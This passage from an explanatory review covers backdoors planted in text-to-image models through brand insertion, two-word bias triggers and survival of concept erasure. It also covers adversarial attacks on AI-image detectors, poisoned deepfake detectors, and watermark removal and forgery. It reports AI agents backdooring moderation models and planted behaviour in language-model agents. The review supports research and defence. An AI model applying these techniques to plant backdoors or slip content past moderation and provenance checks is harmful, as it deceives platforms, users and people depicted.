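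| Text encoder | 88% / 39% | 69% / 25% | 71% / 17% |
| Denoising network | 76% / 25% | 60% / 29% | 67% / 8% |

The share of images in which a person would notice the brand probably lies between the two figures. The classifier could give only three answers, and the increases that Vice and colleagues report imply that it already detected the brand in roughly 14% to 22% of images from the clean generators. The captions, however, were no longer than the prompts and could easily omit a logo. Vice and colleagues say in their summary that the backdoors raised the bias towards the brand more than fivefold, but this is true of only two of the nine combinations.

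The version that leaves the weights unchanged is the simplest, and anyone who reads the code can find it. But users of an online service cannot read its code, so a company could insert paid, hidden advertising on its own server without a backdoor in the model. An outsider would have to alter the weights or poison the training images, as in Silent Branding, which needs no trigger.

Unrequested advertising harms the users who receive it, their audiences and competing brands. Vice and colleagues measured how often the brand appeared, but not whether anyone noticed it or thought more highly of the product.

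### A bias that needs two words

A planted bias that affects every image is fairly easy to find. Banerjee, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this point about political bias in AI models, which shows up consistently. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) make the bias harder to find by triggering it only when two common words, such as "doctor" and "reading", appear in the same prompt.

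To create the poisoned examples, they had GPT-4 write prompts that contained both words and described the extra feature. They generated the images with Midjourney, then left the feature out of the captions. For instance, a picture of a bald president in a red tie got a caption about a president writing a letter. They also included normal pictures for each word on its own, so that the model would learn to add the feature only when both words appeared. Every poisoned pair passed the image-caption matching check used to build LAION-400M.

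For each bias, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with 400 poisoned pictures, then generated 6,000 images from 300 varied prompts that contained both words.

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Clean model | Backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
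| professor, cinematic | woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| doctor, reading | dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

On average, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The paper also reports a success rate of about 93%, but that figure comes from repeating a single short prompt for each bias, and the varied prompts are closer to real use. The paper describes the increase as four- to eightfold, but its table shows increases of 1.6 to 8 times. The images were counted by a vision-language model, which agreed with human judges on 90% to 98% of images in a check of two biases.

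A user can't point to anything wrong in these images, because the prompt asks for a doctor who is reading and the picture shows one. For the same reason, the CLIP score for prompts with both words, which was about 20, never changed by more than 0.1. A single picture of a dark-skinned doctor is also no evidence of a backdoor, because some doctors have dark skin.

A tester who knew the trigger words could find the bias quickly. In 20 images of a doctor reading, the backdoored model would show the feature about 16 times and the clean model about 4 times. But a tester who didn't know the words would have to check a million pairs to cover every combination of 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs or adjectives.

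The backdoor has some effect even when only one trigger word is present, though, which makes the search easier than Naseh and colleagues suggest. When prompts contained only one of the words "professor" and "cinematic", the planted feature appeared in 49% of images on average, compared with 15% for the clean model. For "doctor" and "reading", the figures were 33% and 13%. Testing 2,000 single words could have revealed both biases. It would probably have missed the yellow wall, where one word raised the rate only from 20% to 22%.

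The bias also persisted when Naseh and colleagues mixed the poisoned pictures into datasets of up to 200,000 images. Even when the poisoned pictures made up only 0.2% of the data, the bias rate was well above the clean model's. Further training on up to 50,000 clean images weakened the bias but did not remove it. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, have since developed a method for detecting and reducing planted biases.

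Naseh and colleagues put the cost of an attack at about $13 to $18. This covers GPT-4 and roughly 500 Midjourney pictures, a fifth of which fail the caption check, but not the fine-tuning or the clean pictures.

Whether the result is harmful depends on the feature. Naseh and colleagues point out that the same method could make pictures of some professions more representative. A party could also use it to make its opponents' supporters look unpleasant. The experiments don't measure how much such pictures would influence people, which the researchers leave to future work.

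### Images that nobody asked for

An attacker could also choose a target image that shocks the user or breaks the law. Someone who asks for a picture of a tree might get an explicit image, and a small business might unknowingly publish a drawing of a copyrighted character. SilentBadDiffusion was designed to cause this kind of copyright infringement. The user supplies the trigger without knowing it, and the resulting image harms the user, anyone else who sees it and the company that runs the generator.

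An attacker can make a backdoor produce an offensive image as easily as a teapot or a cat, provided the model can draw it. If the model can't because its training images were filtered, a backdoor in the text encoder is not enough, and the attacker has to alter the denoising network.

A backdoor that makes a common word produce shocking images would not stay hidden for long, because the first user who asks for a tree and gets an explicit picture will probably complain. Such a backdoor might suit an attacker who wants to embarrass a competitor briefly, but not one who wants lasting influence. A backdoor that produces copyrighted material could go unnoticed for longer, since many users would not recognise the material.

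### Removed, but still reachable

Developers sometimes use concept erasure to try to remove a person, an object or explicit content from a finished model. It usually changes the weights so that the concept's name no longer produces its image. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if, before the erasure, someone has planted a backdoor that links a secret trigger to the concept.

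The researchers tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three, RECE, RECELER and AdvUnlearn, were designed to resist attempts to bring an erased concept back. They planted the backdoor in four ways: through mismatched training pictures, in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers, and across the whole denoising network.

The last of these worked best. In the experiments with celebrities, the trigger still produced a recognisable picture of the erased person up to 82.5% of the time. After erasure with RECE, the trigger succeeded 79.7% of the time, compared with 8.8% for a request by name. A developer who checked the model by typing the name would wrongly conclude that the erasure had nearly worked.

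The table gives results for objects and explicit content. The object figures are the share of images that a classifier recognised as the erased object when the prompt contained the trigger. A model without a backdoor would score about 10% by chance. The last two columns count the exposed body parts that a detector found in images from 931 prompts.

| Erasure method | Object, poisoned pictures | Object, whole network | Body parts, no backdoor | Body parts, whole network |
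| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 83.8% | 94.2% | 83 | 897 |
| ESD | 47.7% | 70.8% | 197 | 820 |
| MACE | 64.5% | 73.5% | 45 | 315 |
| RECE | 92.7% | 94.4% | 52 | 819 |
| RECELER | 39.1% | 34.9% | 34 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28.4% | 61.6% | 18 | 38 |

The largest increase in explicit content was about sixteenfold, from 52 to 819. The prompts in that test came from a collection labelled as sexual, so the result shows that the trigger restored access to removed content, but not how often an innocent prompt would produce it. RECELER held up best overall, but it made the model worse at drawing other things.

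Erasure can miss the backdoor because most methods cut the links to a concept's images from its name or from prompts that lead to the same place, while the trigger is a separate link to those images. Whether the backdoor survives depends on which part of the model the backdoor and the erasure each change. A backdoored text encoder turns the trigger into the vector for the concept's name, and a denoising network that has unlearned this vector no longer responds to it. For objects, the encoder backdoor therefore scored close to chance against the five methods that change the denoising network. It succeeded 82.8% of the time against AdvUnlearn, which changes the encoder instead and leaves the denoising network's knowledge intact.

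Braun and colleagues repeated part of the work on newer models. With the whole-network backdoor, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still generate the erased celebrities 71% to 91% of the time after the three erasure methods they could get to work. On FLUX, the backdoor raised the number of exposed body parts from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE. There is little other direct evidence that backdoors work in a diffusion transformer. Erasure was less effective on FLUX even without a backdoor.

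The version that uses only poisoned pictures is the most worrying in theory, because the attacker needs no access to the model. But the poisoned pictures made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, a larger share than Carlini and colleagues could have bought for $1,000 in any of the ten web datasets they studied.

This threat requires an unusual chain of events. Anyone with the original weights can generate the concept without a backdoor, because nothing has been erased from them. The backdoor is useful only if someone else adopts the compromised model, erases the concept, and offers the result to people who cannot get the original. When the attacker then supplies the trigger, the resulting images harm the people depicted and make the company that tried to remove the concept look careless.

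### When other systems use the output

Developers also train models on generated pictures, which could pass a backdoor from one generator to another. Naseh and colleagues gave a generator a bias by training it on poisoned examples, which were another generator's pictures paired with captions that did not mention the planted feature. A generator with a bias backdoor produces the same kind of pair whenever its prompt contains both trigger words.

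At the average rate of 63%, about 630 such prompts would yield 400 biased pictures, the number used in the experiment. That is 0.6% of the prompts in a synthetic dataset of 100,000 images. How likely a dataset is to include that many depends on how common the two words are. Naseh and colleagues did not test a chain of this kind. New captions from a vision-language model would help if they mentioned the red tie or the yellow wall, but a developer who generates pictures already has a prompt for each one and may see no reason to write new captions.

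Diffusion models also clean pictures for other systems, which then rely on the output. Wu and colleagues, for example, tried such a purification step to keep captioners from being fooled. If a cleaner with a backdoor like BadDiffusion's were placed in front of a classifier, an attacker could submit a picture containing the trigger, and the cleaner could pass the attacker's target image to the classifier instead. The classifier's owner would probably look for the fault in the classifier first. BadDiffusion's repair tests show that the swap is possible, but they involved no second system, so they don't show that it would work in a real service.

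### Getting the backdoor to someone

All of this requires people to use the compromised model. Four routes come up repeatedly in the research.

| Route | What the attacker has to do | Who is exposed | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete model on a sharing site | plant the backdoor and attract downloads | people who run the model or use a service built on it | many users choose the original release |
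| LoRA add-on | train a small file for a popular model | people who load it or a model merged with it | unloading the file removes the backdoor |
| Shared dataset | get enough altered pictures into it | users of any model trained on it | filters, new captions, competing clean pictures |
| Copied prompt | hide the trigger in a prompt that others reuse | only people who already run the compromised model | retyping or rewriting the prompt |

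Complete models and add-ons are the most likely routes, because the attacker only has to persuade people to download a file. An add-on takes fewer resources to make, as MELT showed for text encoders. It is also easier to remove, unless someone has merged it into a model's weights and uploaded the result. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, describes how backdoored LoRA add-ons spread through such merges and re-uploads. People who download the merged model may not know it contains the add-on.

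Naseh and colleagues list two other attackers, an insider with access to the training data and the company itself. Neither needs anyone to download a model, because both start with one that people already use.

These possibilities are easy to confuse with ordinary malware hidden in a model file, which is a different and better documented danger. Some models are stored in pickle, a Python file format that can run code as soon as the file is opened, and security researchers have found malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites. This malware runs on the victim's computer before the model generates an image. Safer formats and file scanners address that problem, but *Model-as-a-Trojan* points out that they do not examine how a model behaves once it is running. A model file can therefore pass all these checks and still contain a backdoor in its weights.

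Cases of malicious pickle files are therefore not evidence that anyone is distributing backdoored image generators. The attacks on generators described above come from researchers' experiments. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that no real attacks have happened, because, as Banerjee notes, victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise. With a bias backdoor, the victims may not know that their system was compromised.

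For many criminals, malware is more useful than a backdoored image generator. Making a generator draw the wrong picture does little to help someone steal passwords, for example. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also observes that malicious model packages are often more reliable than learned backdoors, because the harmful part is ordinary code.

### Cheaper attacks on other models

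In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands on the victim's machine. Attackers can compromise image generators by the same routes, but those who can compromise either will usually prefer a coding agent. It can do much more damage because it can act on a computer, while an image generator normally only returns a picture.

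The other finding concerns the skill needed to plant a backdoor. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to backdoor five models that read images, three that check pictures for unsafe content and two that read text in documents. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, edited the weights directly rather than training the models, and designed a faint image pattern as the trigger.

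Seven of the eight runs succeeded, and the safety filters on the agent stopped the other. The successful runs cost between $9.80 and $29.12 each in agent fees, not counting the graphics card on which the agents tested their edits. The agents changed at most 0.023% of a model's weights. The backdoors worked 93% to 100% of the time on the moderation models and 78% to 100% on the text readers, with almost no change in normal performance.

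EvilEdit showed that backdooring an image generator costs little money, but someone first had to work out the formula and know which layers to change. The agents in TrojanMaxxing worked out different edits for different models by themselves, so a person without that knowledge could request a backdoor in plain language. Agents could probably do the same to an image generator, since some of the known edits are simple, but TrojanMaxxing did not test this.

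Many image services screen pictures with a separate model, like the three moderation models in the experiment. An attacker who compromised the screening model could get prohibited pictures past it without tampering with the generator.

AI agents can also detect backdoors. Dabholkar and colleagues gave another agent read-only access to the weights, without a clean copy for comparison, and it flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. Similarly, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant hidden behaviour in language-model agents, and that leading AI agents could find the edits. At least for small direct edits, these results suggest that *Model-as-a-Trojan* is too pessimistic in saying that no scanner can recognise a hidden behaviour in the weights before its trigger appears. However,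 the editing agents in TrojanMaxxing were told to preserve normal performance and were not told to hide from an auditor. A backdoor spread across many weights by fine-tuning may also leave fewer traces.

### Why not just make the fake?

Anyone can now generate fake pictures openly, so an attacker who wants a single forged photograph has hardly any reason to use a backdoor. The attacker can use an ordinary generator, choose the best of many attempts and publish it under a false name. A backdoor would add work and give less control over the result.

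It becomes useful when the attacker wants other people to make and publish the pictures. A rough estimate of the extra images is

extra images = N · q · (s − s_0)

where N is the number of images people make with the model, q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and s and s_0 are the rates at which the backdoored and clean models show the target. Suppose that a downloaded model makes a million images and that one prompt in 2,000 contains both trigger words. With the average rates of Naseh and colleagues, the backdoor adds 1,000,000 · 0.0005 · (0.63 − 0.17) = 230 biased images. An attacker could make that many by hand in an afternoon.

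OpenAI's users make 4 billion images a week, and at that volume the same calculation gives 920,000 extra images every week. Reach is therefore a strong motive for an insider, or for a company or government that controls a popular service, but a weak one for a stranger who uploads a model few people use.

The pictures would also come from thousands of real people with no connection to the attacker, each with their own purpose. That makes them harder to trace than a flood of images from fake accounts. It also shifts the blame to whoever posts an offensive or misleading picture, because saying the generator did it will sound like an excuse. Once backdoors are well known, someone who made a fake on purpose can offer the same excuse.

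Bias is the easiest thing to deny having planted. In the tests by Naseh and colleagues, the clean models already showed the planted features in 7% to 44% of images, and generators pick up many such tendencies from their training data. A company caught with a biased model could plausibly say the model had learned the bias by accident, but it would have a harder time explaining a line of code that adds "Starbucks" to every request for coffee.

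## How attacks help fake images pass as real

Someone who makes a fake image, with or without a backdoor, still needs other people to believe it. People are not good at spotting fakes. In a Microsoft study cited in Zhang and colleagues' review of threats to generative AI, they correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time. A platform or newsroom can add three technical checks, each testing for something different.

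| Check | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | the image resembles the AI images the detector learned from | no such resemblance, perhaps because the generator is new or someone altered the image |
| Watermark | the pixels carry a particular company's hidden signal | little, since many generators add no mark |
| Signed provenance record | who signed the record, and that the file has not changed since | little, since most files have no record and many lose theirs |

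The usual format for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editor or generator writes down how it made the image, computes a hash of the image, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. Microsoft explains that the system uses X.509 certificates, which also identify websites, to link the key to its owner.

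An adversarial perturbation cannot produce a valid signature, because changing even one pixel changes the hash. But the signed record is attached to the file, and software often strips it by accident. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signer told the truth. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake.

### Traces that nobody can see

Early detectors looked for visible mistakes, such as irises of different colours or irregular pupils, but generators now make fewer of these. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes newer detectors that look for subtler traces, such as patterns peculiar to one generator or unnatural regularities in how brightness varies between pixels. Others use a classifier trained on the output of CLIP, or run the diffusion process backwards and examine the result.

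Whatever the trace, the detector turns it into a score f(x) and calls the image AI-generated if

f(x) ≥ τ

where τ is a fixed threshold. The images that score exactly τ form the decision boundary. A detector that relies on invisible traces has to react strongly to tiny differences between pixels, so an equally tiny change, coordinated across many pixels, can push a fake across the boundary.

Carlini and Farid first showed in 2020 that adversarial perturbations can make a detector mistake fake images for real ones. According to Eddoubi and colleagues, Carlini and Farid's perturbations cut a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005 when the attacker had the detector's weights, and to 0.22 when the attacker did not. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a coin flip. A value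 near 0 means the detector almost always rates the real image as more suspicious.

### Detectors under attack

RAID is a benchmark for testing newer detectors in the same way. It contains 216,000 perturbed images, made from 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 fakes from four diffusion models. As in MIRAGE, the researchers computed each perturbation against several models at once, in this case seven detectors.

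They also attacked each of the seven detectors separately. The table gives each detector's AUROC when the attack changed no pixel value by more than 16/255, the limit PhotoGuard uses to protect photographs. In the last column, the attacker had access to the other six detectors but not the one being tested.

| Type of detector | No attack | Attacker has its weights | Attacker has only the other six |
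| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Convolutional network that keeps more fine detail | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Classifier on CLIP's final output | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Convolutional network trained on reconstructed images | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Classifier on several of CLIP's layers | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Network that judges small patches | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
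| CLIP-based network trained on reconstructed images | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Keeping a detector's weights secret gave little protection if the attacker had several similar detectors. An attack computed on only one stand-in usually worked just on detectors of the same family. For example, perturbations computed on a CLIP-based detector fooled the other CLIP-based detectors but hardly affected the first two convolutional networks.

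Results were more mixed for five recent detectors that were not used to build the benchmark. Two fell sharply, one from 0.93 to 0.34 and the other from 0.78 to 0.15. The other three fell by 0.14 to 0.22, to between 0.56 and 0.67. The results for these five are probably the better guide to how well an attack would work on a detector the attacker doesn't know.

All these figures exaggerate how easily a fake passes, because Eddoubi and colleagues also perturbed the real photographs to make them look fake. Someone who only wants to pass off a fake can't alter the real photographs, so they would lower the AUROC by less. The changes were also visible at this strength, with an average structural similarity to the original of only 0.63, though an attack at half the strength still worked well on most of the seven detectors.

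A small test on two commercial detectors comes closer to the real problem. Sightengine detected 66% of 50 unaltered fakes and none of the perturbed versions. Hive's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%, though with so few images, part of that drop could be chance. The researchers also perturbed an AI-generated picture of an explosion that spread online in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine classified the original as fake with 70% confidence and the perturbed copy as real with 91% confidence.

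### Failure without an attacker

Detectors can also fail on images that nobody has tried to disguise. Two of the older detectors, as released, had an AUROC of about 0.45 on RAID's unperturbed images, no better than guessing. RAID's fakes had the same file format and compression as its real photographs, so detectors could not use differences in either to tell them apart. Eddoubi and colleagues suspect that this processing and the unfamiliar images caused the failure. Retraining raised the two detectors' AUROCs to 0.84 and 0.99.

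However, ordinary image damage affects detectors much less than a computed attack of the same size. In a smaller test, random noise lowered the AUROC by 10% to 16%, while computed perturbations lowered it by 65% to 87%. A detector that copes with noise, compression and resizing may therefore still be easy to fool deliberately.

Ordinary image processing can help the detector by damaging the perturbation. Shrinking the attacked images to 64 by 64 pixels brought the patch-based detector's AUROC back to within about 3% of normal, although two other detectors still lost more than half of their AUROC. JPEG compression weakened the attack on the CLIP-based detectors, but most of its effect on the others remained. The RAID perturbations were not designed to survive processing, so an attacker could probably make more resistant ones.

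### A detector that looks the other way

A perturbation has to be computed for each picture. If an attacker can influence how a detector is trained, one trigger can work for every fake. The attacker adds training images that carry the trigger and the label "real", and the detector learns to minimise

average of ℓ(f(x), true label) + λ·average of ℓ(f(x with trigger), "real")

where ℓ is the error on one image and λ reflects how much of the data is poisoned. The first term keeps the detector accurate on everything else. *Real is not True* (2024), a paper on backdoors in deepfake detectors, describes this kind of attack and tries to pick the training images that plant the backdoor most efficiently.

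*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) uses uncommon facial features as the trigger. The attacker has neither the detector nor the original training data, and makes the poisoned faces with a generator. A detector trained on these faces tends to learn that everything from that generator is real, so the attacker also adds some of the generator's faces without the trigger. This teaches the detector to accept as real only the fakes that have the trigger.

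False labels might alert someone who checks the training data, so *Poisoned Forgery Face* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. The method scored 16.39% higher than the best earlier attack on a measure of backdoor success, and its trigger was less visible. That figure is not the share of fakes that pass as real.

All three papers concern faces, and none shows that anyone has poisoned a detector in use. The threat is still plausible, since the AI agents in TrojanMaxxing planted backdoors in three image-moderation models, which do a similar job. Methods for cleaning backdoored models may help with detectors too. A platform can also compare the results of several detectors from unrelated suppliers, because a trigger planted in one should not affect the others.

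### Three places to put a watermark

A watermark is a trace added to an image on purpose, unlike the accidental generator traces that a detector has to find. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups image watermarks into three families by when the mark is added.

The first family adds the mark to a finished image. One network, M, makes a faint change to the image, and a second network, R, learns to recognise it. They train together on

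minimise over M and R: E[ℓ(R(t(M(x))), "marked") + ℓ(R(t(x)), "unmarked")], with a limit on the visible change

Here t is a random edit, such as a crop or a colour filter, so the networks learn a mark that survives common edits. The method works with any generator, but anyone who runs the generator without M gets unmarked images.

The second family builds the mark into the weights. Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, fine-tunes the image decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every image it produces contains the same hidden string of bits, m. In outline, the new decoder D′ minimises

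ℓ(R(D′(z)), m) + λ·(difference between D′(z) and D(z))

where z is a latent, D is the original decoder and R now reads out the bits. The method is nearly the same as BadT2I's, except that the mark needs no trigger. Another method, SleeperMark, does use one. It fine-tunes the denoising network so that the mark appears only for certain prompts.

A watermark built into a model's weights is hard to avoid when the model runs on a company's own server, but easy to remove from an open model. Anyone who has the files can fine-tune the watermark away or restore the original decoder, just as they can replace a backdoored text encoder. Such watermarks are therefore a poor way to label images from people who don't want them labeled.

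Methods in the third family hide the mark in the starting noise without changing the model's weights. For example, a secret key can turn the message into random-looking bits, each of which decides whether one noise value is positive or negative. The values still follow a bell curve, so to anyone without the key, the images are as good and as varied as before. To check an image, the company runs a deterministic sampler backwards to estimate the starting noise, then reads off the signs.

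The estimate is imperfect, so each bit is repeated many times. If 64 noise values carry the same bit and the checker recovers each sign correctly only 70% of the time, a majority vote is still right more than 99.9% of the time. The check is slow because the computer has to retrace the denoising steps for every image.

### When do enough bits match?

Editing damages some of the bits, so a checker cannot insist on a perfect match. Take a 48-bit mark and a rule that accepts an image if at least 41 bits agree with the company's string. A marked image can then lose seven bits and still pass. If every bit read from an unmarked image is like a fair coin flip, the chance that it passes is

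Σ from k = 41 to 48: C(48, k)/2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941/281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

or about 3 in 10 million, where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. A check of 10 billion unmarked images would still wrongly accept about 3,100. If the company gave each of 1,000 customers a different string and compared every image with all of them, the chance of a false match would rise to about 3 in 10,000.

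Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that the coin-flip assumption is usually wrong. Suppose the bits came in 24 pairs, and both bits in a pair always had the same value when read from an unmarked image. If the bits in each pair of the company's own string were also equal, 21 matching pairs would be enough to pass. The chance of that is about 1.4 in 10,000, more than 400 times the chance with independent coin flips.

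Gowal and colleagues therefore measure the error rate instead of deriving it. They run the checker on n images known to be unmarked and give a new image x the value

p(x) = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high as x)/(n + 1)

A low p(x) means that unmarked images rarely score as high as x. The calculation requires no assumption about the bits, but with n test images the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1). Supporting a claim of 3 in 10 million would take more than 3 million test images, and they would have to resemble the images that people submit.

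### SynthID

SynthID is a watermark from Google DeepMind, where Gowal and colleagues work. By October 2025, it had marked more than 10 billion images and video frames. The company chose to mark finished images because one system can then cover all its current and future generators. If each model had its own built-in mark, the company would need to run many checkers on every picture.

The researchers tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID for outside partners that hides 136 bits in an image. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 images and set each detector to mistake 0.1% of unmarked images for marked ones. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked images, while the best of its seven rivals detected 90.62%. With each edit at its strongest, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. Human raters noticed fewer flaws in SynthID-O's images than in those of any rival.

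These are excellent results for ordinary handling, but they were measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 false matches per million unmarked images. A platform that checks every upload would need a stricter standard. The tests also included no edits designed to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and that they aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people without access to the system's weights.

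Google can improve the checker at any time but, like an artist who uses Glaze, cannot update a picture that is already online.

The invisible mark has mattered more since August 2026, when Google began letting users turn off the visible label on AI content while keeping the invisible mark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Users cannot turn off the label in countries that require it by law, according to the Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026) in *谷歌撤下最后一道护栏*. Elsewhere, viewers may see no sign that an image is AI-generated unless they run a checker.

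### Removing a mark

Recent removal attacks work against all three families of watermarks. Cao and colleagues attacked nine watermarking methods using only a public diffusion model, with no access to the methods themselves. On average, the share of watermark bits decoded correctly fell to 53.14%, where guessing would give 50%, and the images showed no obvious damage. A faster version of the attack took half a second per image.

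They also reported complete success against SynthID, but on only 20 images. An attack with a true success rate of 86% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 20. The result shows that the mark can be removed without inside knowledge, but the sample is too small to estimate the success rate precisely. Cao and colleagues also found that a separate classifier could often recognise images that had been through their attack, so removing the mark may leave a detectable trace.

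Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) found in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that even a simple method, adding a second watermark, suppresses the first. They tested 96 combinations of datasets and watermarks. When they first identified the existing watermark, they could cut its bit accuracy by 25% to 48%.

The lower end of that range is enough to defeat many checks. If a 48-bit mark drops from 100% to 75% accuracy, 36 bits match on average. If the errors are independent, only about 6% of images would still reach the threshold of 41. A company could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but then more unmarked images would reach it by chance.

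### Can any watermark be strong?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that poor design does not fully explain these failures. It calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without noticeably lowering output quality. It then shows that no watermark can be strong if the attacker can judge whether an image is still a good response to the prompt and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good.

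By repeating such changes and rejecting the bad ones, the attacker takes a random walk through the set of good images. If the walk can reach all of that set and goes on for long enough, its end point hardly depends on where it began. The chance that the checker still finds the mark is then at most

p_false + η

where p_false is the chance that it accepts a good image unrelated to the key, and η measures how much the end point still depends on the start. With p_false at 3 in 10 million and η at 0.01, the mark would survive in about 1% of cases. A company could protect the mark only by accepting more false matches, which would make it useless as evidence.

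The logic is sound, so the argument depends on how well its assumptions fit real images. The first ability is easy to accept, because judging an image is usually easier than making one, and current models can do it. The second is harder to assess. Many image models can repaint part of a picture convincingly, but nobody knows whether a series of such changes can lead from any good image to any other, or how many steps the walk would need. If it needed a billion steps, the result would matter little in practice.

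The definition of quality matters even more. The argument assumes the image can change into any other good response to the same prompt. That is fine for someone who wants a convincing flood in a city street, since any flooded street will do. But if someone needs a particular face, document or scene to stay exactly as it is, the walk has to stay in a much smaller set of images and might never get far enough from the mark.

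*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) seems to contradict *Watermarks in the Sand*, with a security proof against attackers who can query the checker in batches. Both results can be true if the attackers face different limits. Those limits cannot only concern access to the checker, because the attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* never uses it. A proof of security also has to limit how much the attacker may compute or change.

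The attacks of 2026 matter more in practice than the theorem because they took seconds, kept the picture recognisably the same and did not need a long random walk. Current watermarks fail well before they reach any theoretical limit.

### Real photographs with false marks

An attacker can remove a watermark to help a fake image pass as real, or forge one to make a real photograph pass as fake. For example, if a journalist published a photograph of soldiers beating a prisoner, someone could copy a generator's watermark onto it, and the army could then cite the official checker's result as evidence that the photograph was fake. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns that such forgery would add to the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss true evidence as AI-generated. A forger can also put a company's watermark on a vile image to make it look as if the company's generator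 produced it.

The 3-in-10-million figure is the chance that an unmarked image passes by accident, so it offers no protection against a forger who deliberately adds the matching bits.

Watermarks placed in the starting noise are especially vulnerable to forgery. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) explains that such a mark belongs to the noise and is unrelated to the prompt or the content of the picture. An attacker can therefore transfer it from a marked image to a real photograph, or generate a different image that carries it.

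Watermarks added after generation are vulnerable too. *WMCopier* (2025) forges them after learning from a collection of marked images, and its researchers worked with Amazon on possible defences. SynthID is meant to prevent copying by making each watermark depend on its image, so that it does not fit another. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) was designed to forge these image-dependent watermarks too, and it needs only one marked image and no access to the watermarking system.

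*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Microsoft, 2026) describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. For example, someone could use an AI editor to change a trivial detail in a real photograph. The editor would add a genuine AI watermark, and many viewers would conclude that the whole scene was invented.

*Reject and Report* proposes a watermark that reveals when someone has forged it, so the checker can report a forgery instead of blaming the generator. Detecting such forgeries deserves more attention than it has had, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and false marks can do more damage as more people rely on them.

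### Using the checks together

The checks have different weaknesses, so using them together can make up for the weaknesses of each. A watermark can hold a pointer to a signed record in an online database. If a social network strips the record from the file, the checker can use the pointer to find it in the database. If someone has copied the watermark from another picture, the pointer leads to that picture's record, and the mismatch reveals the forgery.

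Google has explored a similar safeguard, in which it can store a compact numerical description of each image it generates and accept a watermark only if the image also matches one of these descriptions. A forger then has to imitate an image that Google produced. The method becomes less reliable as descriptions accumulate, because more images will match by coincidence. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest keeping each description for a limited time.

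Microsoft modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and stored descriptions. Only 20 gave what it calls high-confidence authentication, The Decoder reported. All 20 needed either a valid C2PA record that matched the image or a watermark that led to such a record. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to forensic specialists. This seems right, since people could cite a vague result such as "possibly AI" to support a false claim about an image.

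It also asks social networks to preserve C2PA records when people upload pictures, as Paoli (2026) reported in *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media*. This would probably help honest users more than any improvement in watermarking, because they can now lose their evidence just by uploading a picture.

A platform that adds a detector has to decide how to combine it with its other checks. If it flags an image whenever any check raises an alarm, it catches more fakes but also gets the false alarms of every check. If it flags an image only when all the checks raise an alarm, an attacker has to fool only one of them.

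Even together, watermarks, provenance records and detectors cannot show that an image without a watermark or record is real. Someone can avoid the first two checks without attacking anything by using an open generator that adds neither, which leaves only the detector.

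## Finding and removing backdoors

The way to defend against a backdoor depends on what the defender has access to. A company that runs a generator can check every prompt for a trigger, but someone who has just downloaded a model has no suspicious prompt to examine and must search the model itself. Once defenders know a model has a backdoor, they want to remove it without ruining its images.

### When every word has the same map

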